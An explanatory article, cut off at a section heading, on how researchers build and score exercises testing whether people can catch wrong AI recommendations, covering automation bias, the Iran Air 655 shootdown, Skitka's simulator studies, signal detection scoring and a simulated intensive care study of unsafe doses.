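# Human oversight exercises: can people check AI recommendations under time pressure and with incomplete data?

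## What does it mean to check an AI recommendation?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors or reviews what an AI system recommends or does, and can change or stop it. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis, a recruiter working through a software-ranked list of applicants, and an officer confirming a target that an algorithm has picked. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, and chatbot providers routinely advise users to check the answers. Researchers use oversight exercises to study whether people can do this. Participants make simulated decisions with an AI's recommendations in front of them. The experimenters make some of the recommendations wrong and record which ones people accept.

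The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject a recommendation. Many researchers use "operator", "overseer" or "human in the loop" instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the last phrase to three fields. The human's role was to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback for training in machine learning. Reviewers override a recommendation when they reject or change it. A seeded error is a wrong recommendation planted by experimenters.

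### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Oversight can mean approving each decision before it takes effect, watching a system that acts by itself and stepping in when something goes wrong, or reviewing the system's performance across many decisions.

Checking an AI recommendation can mean approving each action or monitoring the system and stopping it when necessary, and some systems can be switched between the two. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a soldier must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a soldier halts it. An operator who looks away for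 ten seconds delays a shot in semi-automatic mode but lets one go ahead in automatic mode.

Reviewing overall performance takes different skills. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical setting in which one person monitors the system's technical functioning in aggregate while doctors evaluate individual outputs. Aggregate review can reveal a pattern that no single case shows, such as a higher error rate for one group of patients, but it comes too late for patients already treated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

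AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, further blur the distinction between using a system and overseeing it. They ask for permission as they go, so the same person does both, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

### What a check requires

Clicking "approve" is not enough to count as checking a recommendation. The EDPS considers human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, even if that person is formally responsible for the decision. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

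A reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong before they can change the outcome. Often they have no reason to suspect a problem, because an AI system working outside its competence may not signal this or hand the case to a person.

To check an AI recommendation, a reviewer needs evidence other than the AI's own output. Someone who sees only the recommendation and the system's explanation can test whether they are consistent, but an explanation can be consistent with a recommendation when both are wrong. A pilot can check other instruments, and a doctor can examine the patient. Software developers supervising AI agents can read the code, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers take the shortcut of treating the agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

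Finally, the reviewer must be able to act on their judgement. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

Ditz and colleagues use a related list of four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. "Epistemic access" is knowing enough about the system and the consequences of intervening, and "causal power" is being able to change what happens. A tired or threatened reviewer lacks "self-control", and a reviewer worn down by bad working conditions may lack "fitting intentions", the motivation to do the job properly.

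### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The term comes from aviation psychology, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, applied it to errors people make when they use automated cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour on a scan because the software didn't mark it.

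During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made fatal errors of commission when they fired at coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army had trained its operators through rote drills and preferred the automatic mode for its speed. Yet in some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

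Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure to automation bias. It means rejecting a system's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) stress in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the two tendencies are distinct. Someone who relies far too much on algorithms can't also be averse to them, but someone without automation bias is not necessarily averse and may simply be using them well.

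Both definitions depend on how much reliance the system's accuracy warrants, so a single mistake proves little. A person who follows an adviser that is right 94 times in 100 will sometimes make an error by doing so, but may still do better than by working alone. The case for calling a mistake bias is much stronger when the reviewer had access to better evidence and did not use it. Even then, the reviewer may have never looked at the contrary evidence, looked at it and discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. Because the causes can differ in this way, Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance", warning that it encourages organisations to prescribe more training or new procedures for errors that may have other causes.

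### Iran Air Flight 655

The standard example of a crew rejecting correct system output is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after first detecting it. The attack killed 290 people, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

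The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the mistake from the ship's data tapes. An operator checking the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radar queries with an identifying code, left his query aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He picked up a military code, probably from a plane on the ground, and announced an F-14. In the last minute or so, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Aegis data showed it climbing steadily, past 12,000 feet, with a civilian transponder code. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have read the altitude on the console in front of him, but he told investigators he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment"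 as an explanation, in which people already sure of what is happening discard data that do not fit.

Later accounts often overstate what the crew rejected. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but it could not have done so. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. An operator first labeled the contact "unknown-assumed enemy", and military aircraft can also transmit civilian-type codes. The correct output that the crew set aside was only the altitude and the code, and "rejected" is too strong a word even for that, since the key adviser never looked.

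In the Department of Defense file, Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude report settled the decision, given everything else the captain faced, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. He made the decision roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, during a gun battle.

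Over-reliance also played a part that day. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018) describes how the commander of the Sides, a nearby frigate, watched the same contact climb, saw no sign of a fighter's electronic emissions and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his, and did not pass on his assessment.

### From control rooms to cockpits

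The worry that people make poor supervisors of machines predates the Vincennes incident. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She argued that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

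Bainbridge used psychology to explain why people do both jobs badly. Manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again in an emergency, when the plant behaves most strangely. Operators in active control keep an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, and manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. A monitor who must take over suddenly has no such picture. On monitoring, laboratory studies had found that even motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write a log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

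Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, no one can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person monitoring it can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has no clear basis for that judgement. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her conclusion is too strong when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, such as a symptom nobody entered in the record, but it fits cases where both work from the same data and the machine makes better decisions. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, contending that long use of these systems weakens the abilities needed to supervise them.

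Bainbridge's analysis included little measurement. Measurements came in the 1990s from a programme that Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's final report on the programme, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a desktop flight simulation. Each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid, which displayed a message about each event and recommended a response.

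Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students in advance that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they had no good reason to believe the aid over the instruments.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
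| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students who had the aid performed better overall (bottom row) but did much worse on the twelve events where it was silent or wrong. Subtracting the third row from the fourth shows that they responded correctly to between five and six of those events, while students without the aid got nearly all twelve right. The overall result favors the aid, but the simulation counted every event equally, and in a real cockpit one missed warning could outweigh many small gains.

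The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was really 94 percent, so blind faith does not explain the result. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, tested some remedies. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Adding a crew member made no significant difference, and neither did ordering people to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two types of error beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 under the usual training to 2.59, but did not change the number of missed events.

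The programme also tested professional pilots, which matters because its other participants were students earning course credit. Mosier and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most dials, through flight scenarios with similar traps. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis after the fact, so it cannot establish that feeling accountable caused the checking. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there.

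### Why researchers use simulations

False memories of this sort are one reason real incidents are poor evidence of how people check recommendations. The Vincennes investigators compared testimony with data tapes and found that several witnesses remembered altitudes the system had never displayed at that point. Most workplaces keep no such record of what a reviewer saw and when.

Serious errors are also rare. If a system makes one in every thousand cases, an observer would have to watch reviewers handle about 100,000 cases to see them face 100 errors. In many fields, nobody can tell afterwards which recommendations were wrong. For example, if a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, the defendant can't commit the predicted crime, so its absence doesn't show whether the score was right.

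Planting errors in live work would solve both problems, but it would give some patients the wrong drug. Bainbridge also objected that operators stop trusting a computer if engineers artificially raise its failure rate to keep them alert. Laboratory studies have a similar problem, because a high share of seeded errors may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. But in a simulation the experimenters know the right answer to every case, can give the same case to a hundred people, and harm no one when a participant makes a mistake. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, similarly recommended that the Navy's live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners and transmit the matching codes, close to other drones playing the attackers.

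## How is an oversight exercise built and scored?

Every oversight exercise needs an answer key, because without one nobody can tell a good override from a bad one. In a missile exercise, for example, the people flying the drones know which ones are standing in for airliners.

### Choosing the task and the reviewers

Some answer keys come from later events, and others from the way researchers made the cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten earlier datasets, which include both kinds of answer key. In one dataset, laypeople predicted whether convicted offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested, and records later showed who was. In another, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which online workers had written for the purpose.

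Many professional decisions have no single right answer. For example, nobody knows the ideal dose of fluid for a particular patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore planted only extreme overdoses and underdoses when they tested doctors in a simulated ward. They acknowledge that this may inflate the share of errors the doctors stopped. An exercise built this way can't show how doctors would handle a dose that is only somewhat too high.

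Researchers usually have to choose between recruiting many laypeople and a few experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty used laypeople, mostly online workers, and the average experiment had 309 participants. The intensive care simulation had 38 doctors. Experiments with laypeople can show whether a new screen layout changes how often people accept advice, but laypeople lack the background knowledge that leads a doctor to question an odd dose.

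### Planting the errors

A reviewer who meets a bad recommendation in the first case may distrust everything that follows. Festor and colleagues gave every doctor a safe recommendation in the first case, then three more safe ones and two unsafe ones in varying order. They also told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

If each person sees only two seeded errors, their hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Larger exercises have the same problem to a lesser degree. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of decision aids and found that the median trial had 89 participants making 28 decisions each. If one in ten recommendations were wrong, each participant would see about three errors. Experimenters therefore have a reason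 to seed errors far more often than a usable system would make them.

In seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI. Most of the others used a real model. A real model makes more realistic mistakes, but experimenters have less control over how many it makes and how hard they are to spot.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test they are developing to measure how well people work with AI. It combines the two approaches by having a real language model draft a document and a program then insert errors. The team first told the model to state a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which gave the trap away. The inserted errors imitate two common faults of machine-written summaries, which are adding claims that the source does not contain and omitting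 relevant content. The test also places true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that candidates can't score well by distrusting anything odd.

Their trials also show why an exercise must control access to other AI tools. When the team gave the model the source material and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A participant with a chatbot open in another window could therefore pass without checking anything.

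### Time, information and the order of events

The time limit determines which ways of checking are possible. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. To learn how much of the difficulty comes from the time limit, an experimenter has to give the same cases to another group with more time. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because scoring speed would reward candidates who forward the AI's work without reading it.

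The material must also contain the evidence a reviewer needs to find the error, because without it a rejection is only a guess. To study the effect of missing data, researchers remove some of this evidence and compare the results with those of reviewers who have all of it.

Most experiments then record two judgements, one before the participant sees the AI's prediction and one after. The first shows what the person would have decided without the AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to ensure that they had read it. They then predicted again and rated their confidence again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a sequence, at least in part.

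Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's may change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Answering first is itself a proposed remedy for automation bias, and researchers class it as a form of cognitive forcing. Participants may therefore look more independent than staff who see the recommendation as soon as they open a case. Comparing them with a second group that gets the recommendation from the start can show how large the difference is.

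In the experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer, because nobody in a pilot with ten students had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement, a signal that few workplaces give reviewers.

The last step is the debrief. Festor and colleagues told the doctors that the recommendations were invented, so that the experience would not affect their view of real systems. Experimenters can also ask why a reviewer accepted a seeded error, but they need to check the answers against recordings because reviewers may have false memories, as the pilots did.

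### Where the exercise takes place

Written cases are the most common form of oversight exercise. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 206 trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and 68 took place in real settings. The main alternatives are a physical simulator, a wargame or tabletop exercise, and a blind trial, in which staff handle test cases during ordinary work without knowing which cases are tests.

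| Form | What it can measure | What it cannot measure well |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Hit and false alarm rates across many cases, and the effect of changing one feature | Behaviour amid interruptions, colleagues and real responsibility |
| Physical simulator | Where people look, whom they consult and how they use equipment | One person's error rates, because each case takes several minutes |
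| Wargame or tabletop exercise | How a group shares authority, argues over advice and handles the consequences | Error rates, because groups make few decisions and soon face different situations |
| Blind trial inside ordinary work | What staff do under their normal workload | Responses to errors too dangerous to plant, and the reasons for a decision |

Experimenters using a simulator have to standardise people as well as equipment. A researcher played the nurse in every session of the intensive care simulation and could give only scripted replies. Realism also causes technical problems. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but the team got usable data from only 19 of the 38.

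In a wargame, teams play commanders or officials, and an umpire decides what follows from their moves. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario. The workshops run by Faas and colleagues resembled a tabletop exercise. After checking the marks, each small group discussed how it had approached the task and designed an interface that would have helped. The workshops produced an account of what reviewers want, such as a clear idea of their own responsibilities, but no estimate of how many errors they would catch.

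For a blind trial, managers can add prepared cases to the normal workload and withdraw them before anyone acts on the decision. Where that is too risky, researchers can study mistakes the AI makes in normal use. Wang and Baiocchi describe "silent" deployment, in which the software produces a recommendation for every case but shows staff only some of them. A hospital could show recommendations only for patients with even record numbers. Staff would know when they had advice, so the trial would not be fully blind, but it would compare decisions on real patients with and without the AI.

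### Hits, false alarms and costs

Researchers score a yes-or-no task with two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Some, including Berger and colleagues, reverse these terms, so that following correct advice counts as a hit.

Suppose an AI makes 200 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong. The base rate of errors is 10 percent, and the AI alone is 90 percent accurate. A reviewer rejects 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations (a hit rate of 80 percent) and 36 of the 180 correct ones (a false alarm rate of 20 percent). Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a recommendation selects the other answer. The final decisions are therefore right in 160 cases, or 80 percent: the 16 wrong recommendations the reviewer rejected and the 144 correct ones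 the reviewer accepted. The review lowered accuracy by ten points because there were nine times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so even a 20 percent false alarm rate added more errors than the reviewer removed.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. The reviewer prevented 16 mistakes by rejecting wrong recommendations and introduced 36 by rejecting correct ones. Even ignoring the reviewer's time, oversight therefore reduces harm overall only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 2.25 times (36/16) as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

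Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the AI reads scans, its 20 errors are all missed tumours, and the reviewer's 36 false alarms send healthy people for a second scan, the reviewer is well worth having. But if many of the false alarms are cases where the reviewer dismissed a tumour the AI had found, each does as much harm as a tumour the AI missed, and the reviewer is no longer worth having.

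### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A reviewer can raise their hit rate by rejecting more recommendations, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to reject from the ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. It assumes that every recommendation raises some doubt, and that the reviewer rejects it when the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but some correct ones raise more doubt than some wrong ones.

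Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard version of the model, in which both ranges are bell curves of equal width and the unit is their standard deviation. The formula is:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The reviewer in the example has a d' of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Someone who rejected recommendations at random would have a d' of 0, however many they rejected.

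The response criterion describes where the threshold lies:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive value means that the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a negative value that they reject readily. In the example c is exactly zero, which sounds ideal but is a poor choice when nine recommendations in ten are correct. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. Counting only the costs of mistakes, it becomes:

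best threshold = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A miss means accepting a wrong recommendation. The result is a likelihood ratio. The reviewer should reject a recommendation only when the evidence is at least that many times more likely to appear with a wrong recommendation than with a correct one. If a miss and the rejection of a correct recommendation are equally harmful, the ratio in the example is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The reviewer was rejecting at a ratio of 1.

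A reviewer with the same sensitivity and the threshold that maximizes accuracy would catch only about six of the 20 errors and reject about three correct recommendations. Accuracy would be just under 92 percent, barely better than the AI alone. The reviewer's actual threshold would be right if a miss were nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is between 2.25 and nine times as harmful, the reviewer is useful but rejects too often. Above nine times, they reject too rarely.

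The share of seeded errors can determine whether a reviewer improves or reduces accuracy. If the experimenters had made 100 of the 200 recommendations wrong, the same hit and false alarm rates would have raised accuracy from 50 to 80 percent. With these rates, and if misses and false alarms count equally, review helps only when more than 20 percent of recommendations are wrong. An exercise with one wrong recommendation in three could therefore show a large benefit from reviewers who would lower the accuracy of a system that is right nine times in ten. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers calculate the effect for their own system, provided that reviewers behave the same way when errors are rarer.

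Small samples make all these scores uncertain. By the usual calculation, catching 16 of 20 errors is compatible with a true hit rate of about 58 to 92 percent. A perfect score is also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of errors, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. They also advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

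### Why the override rate says little

The reviewer in the example overrides 52 of the 200 recommendations, or 26 percent. Two other reviewers could have the same override rate and perform quite differently:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Correct recommendations rejected (of 180) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects almost at random | 5 | 47 | 69% |
| The reviewer in the example | 16 | 36 | 80% |
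| Catches every error | 20 | 32 | 84% |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell these people apart. If the rate falls over a year, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations.

Agreement with the AI is just as ambiguous, since someone may agree because they would have given the same answer anyway. Eight of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Some researchers therefore use the participant's first answer to calculate two more measures. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people adopted the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they kept their first answer when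 it was right and the AI's was wrong.

Berger and colleagues' results show why both are necessary. When people and AI disagreed, people kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80 percent of the time, but they also rejected correct advice 66 percent of the time. Together the averages imply a d' of only about 0.43. The 80 percent figure therefore mostly reflects people sticking with their first answer, right or wrong, rather than careful checking. These figures cover only the third or so of cases in which person and AI disagreed. They leave out cases where a reviewer independently makes the same mistake as the AI, which an ordinary hit rate would count as misses.

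### Weight of advice

Doses and forecasts need another measure, because a reviewer can move part of the way towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a doctor first chooses 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 160 and the doctor settles on 130, the doctor has moved 30 of the 60 millilitres towards the advice, so the weight is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight on advice from a company's AI was 0.38, so participants moved a little over a third of the way towards the advice on average.

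The average weight depends heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose a participant fully adopts advice that is 10 units from their first estimate and ignores advice that is 100 units away. The two weights are 1 and 0, so their simple average is 0.5. Fitting a single weight to both cases by least squares produces about 0.01, because that method gives larger gaps more influence. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero, and it gives erratic values when the two are very close.

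Earlier studies suggested that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own estimate, although *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* questions whether those studies were designed to show this. If the effect is real, a doctor might give a seeded overdose little weight without recognizing the error, because the overdose is usually far from the doctor's first choice. To rule this out, the exercise needs some correct recommendations that are equally far from reviewers' first choices.

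### Which comparisons are needed

The 200-case example compares the reviewer with the AI alone but doesn't measure how well the reviewer would have done without the AI. A complete exercise measures the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails. The second is error detection, in which the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The third is synergy, in which the person and AI together do better than either would alone. Only the full comparison can establish synergy.

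Two of Berger and colleagues' datasets show how much it matters whether people with AI advice are compared with people alone or with the AI alone. People working alone judged 51 percent of the hotel reviews correctly, and the AI judged 87 percent correctly. Even if advice had raised people's accuracy by 20 points, they would still have been 16 points behind the AI. When the task was to tell positive book reviews from negative ones, people alone scored 88 percent and the AI scored 84 percent, so people alone set the higher standard.

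The comparison also has to be fair. In 21 of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, participants did the task first without the AI and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Randomly assigning participants to different groups avoids this. When experimenters seed errors, they set the AI's accuracy themselves, so the score has to be adjusted for the real base rate of errors before it can be used to judge a real system.

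A fourth comparison is with a different use of the reviewers' time. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and the AI judged each case independently and a second person settled any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

### When the same person sees the AI repeatedly

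After many cases with an AI, a reviewer may have learned where it tends to fail, or fallen into the habit of accepting whatever it suggests. They may also have lost some skill at doing the task alone. Every trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review gave at least some participants the AI more than once, but only 51 of the 274 examined how its effect changed with exposure or whether it lasted after the AI was removed.

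Wang and Baiocchi propose comparing people on the same day who have different histories with the AI. The accuracy figures here are invented to show how the comparison works:

| History with the AI | Accuracy on day 20 |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time today | 88% |
| Has had it every day, including today | 84% |
| Had it every day until yesterday | 76% |

The immediate effect of the AI is a gain of eight points (88 − 80). The habituation effect, the change from getting used to the AI, is a loss of four (84 − 88). Adding them gives the global effect, a gain of four. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. It is a loss of four points (76 − 80), a sign that skills have faded. A trial with only the first and third groups would show the four-point gain but neither loss.

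To obtain all four groups, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. It randomly assigns some people to have the AI throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at staggered times, and the rest stop at staggered times.

A common and cheaper design, which 52 of the trials used, switches the AI on and off at random from one case to the next. Its weakness is that what people learn from cases with advice affects how they handle cases without it, and nobody experiences constant use. Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of the resulting error for a simple model of growing automation bias. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, it is switched on for half the cases, and constant use would make people up to 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. By their formula, a long trial would then underestimate the effect of constant use on accuracy by eight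 percentage points.

In this model, growing automation bias improves accuracy because people agree more often with both right and wrong recommendations, and most are right. But it would also lower the hit rate. An exercise on repeated exposure therefore has to track hits and false alarms over time as well as overall accuracy, especially where a missed error has serious consequences.

The double wedge design needs many participants. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect better than case-by-case switching when carry-over was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Both figures are well above the median of 89 in the trials they reviewed. Hospital colleagues may also influence each other's opinion of the AI, so researchers may have to randomise whole sites instead of individual doctors.

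## When do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Doctors in a simulated intensive care ward and law students reading court files rejected most of the wrong recommendations they received. These are among the better results for human oversight. Across experiments, people with AI advice generally do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better at the task.

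### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Festor and colleagues had 38 doctors each treat six simulated patients with sepsis, for 228 cases in all. Each patient was a mannequin with a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. The doctors assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the AI's doses and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

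The doctors stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones, which gives a d' of about 1.5. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for the unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the dose. Festor et al. reasoned that the senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose, but the experiment did not test this.

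Judging by the percentages, doctors failed to stop 13 unsafe doses and asked for help with about seven of them. They asked at a similar rate, 57 percent, across all the unsafe cases, so there is little sign that missing an error made them more likely to ask. But the doctors whose doses moved furthest towards the unsafe recommendation tended to ask for help. Junior doctors wanted a second opinion in 70 percent of cases and senior doctors in 28 percent. Juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses, but the two groups were about level when requests for help were counted as catches.

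If stopping a safe recommendation were as harmful as letting an unsafe one through, reviewers with these rates would reduce harm only if more than about a quarter of recommendations were unsafe. In the simulation, a third were. Stopping a safe recommendation is probably less harmful, though, because the doctor can still give the dose they would have chosen anyway. Some of the false alarms may also have been reasonable disagreements, since the doctors' own first doses for the same patient varied widely.

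Some doctors may have refused an extreme dose but still moved towards it. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both juniors, first stopped the unsafe dose and then accepted it.

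The eye-tracking data suggest how the doctors spotted the errors. They looked at the AI's screen 37 percent more often when the recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but looked no more often at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same recordings in more detail. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself, although the screen also displayed four explanations, including the data that had most influenced the AI and its prediction of how the dose would affect the patient's risk of death. Doctors rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at them. Only 19 doctors had usable recordings, so the researchers could not rule out a real difference in attention to the explanations between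 safe and unsafe advice.

The doctors may have seen no need to look again. They had just assessed the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out. If so, they found the error by comparing the recommendation with the dose they had chosen.

The conditions also favored careful checking. The doctors had no time limit, and the 19 with usable recordings took 5.4 minutes per patient on average. They had no other patients to attend to and made one decision per patient. However, the task was less familiar than real work in one respect, because intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. The 83 percent figure therefore applies to specialists who had time to think and were shown extreme, invented errors.

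### Court files with citations

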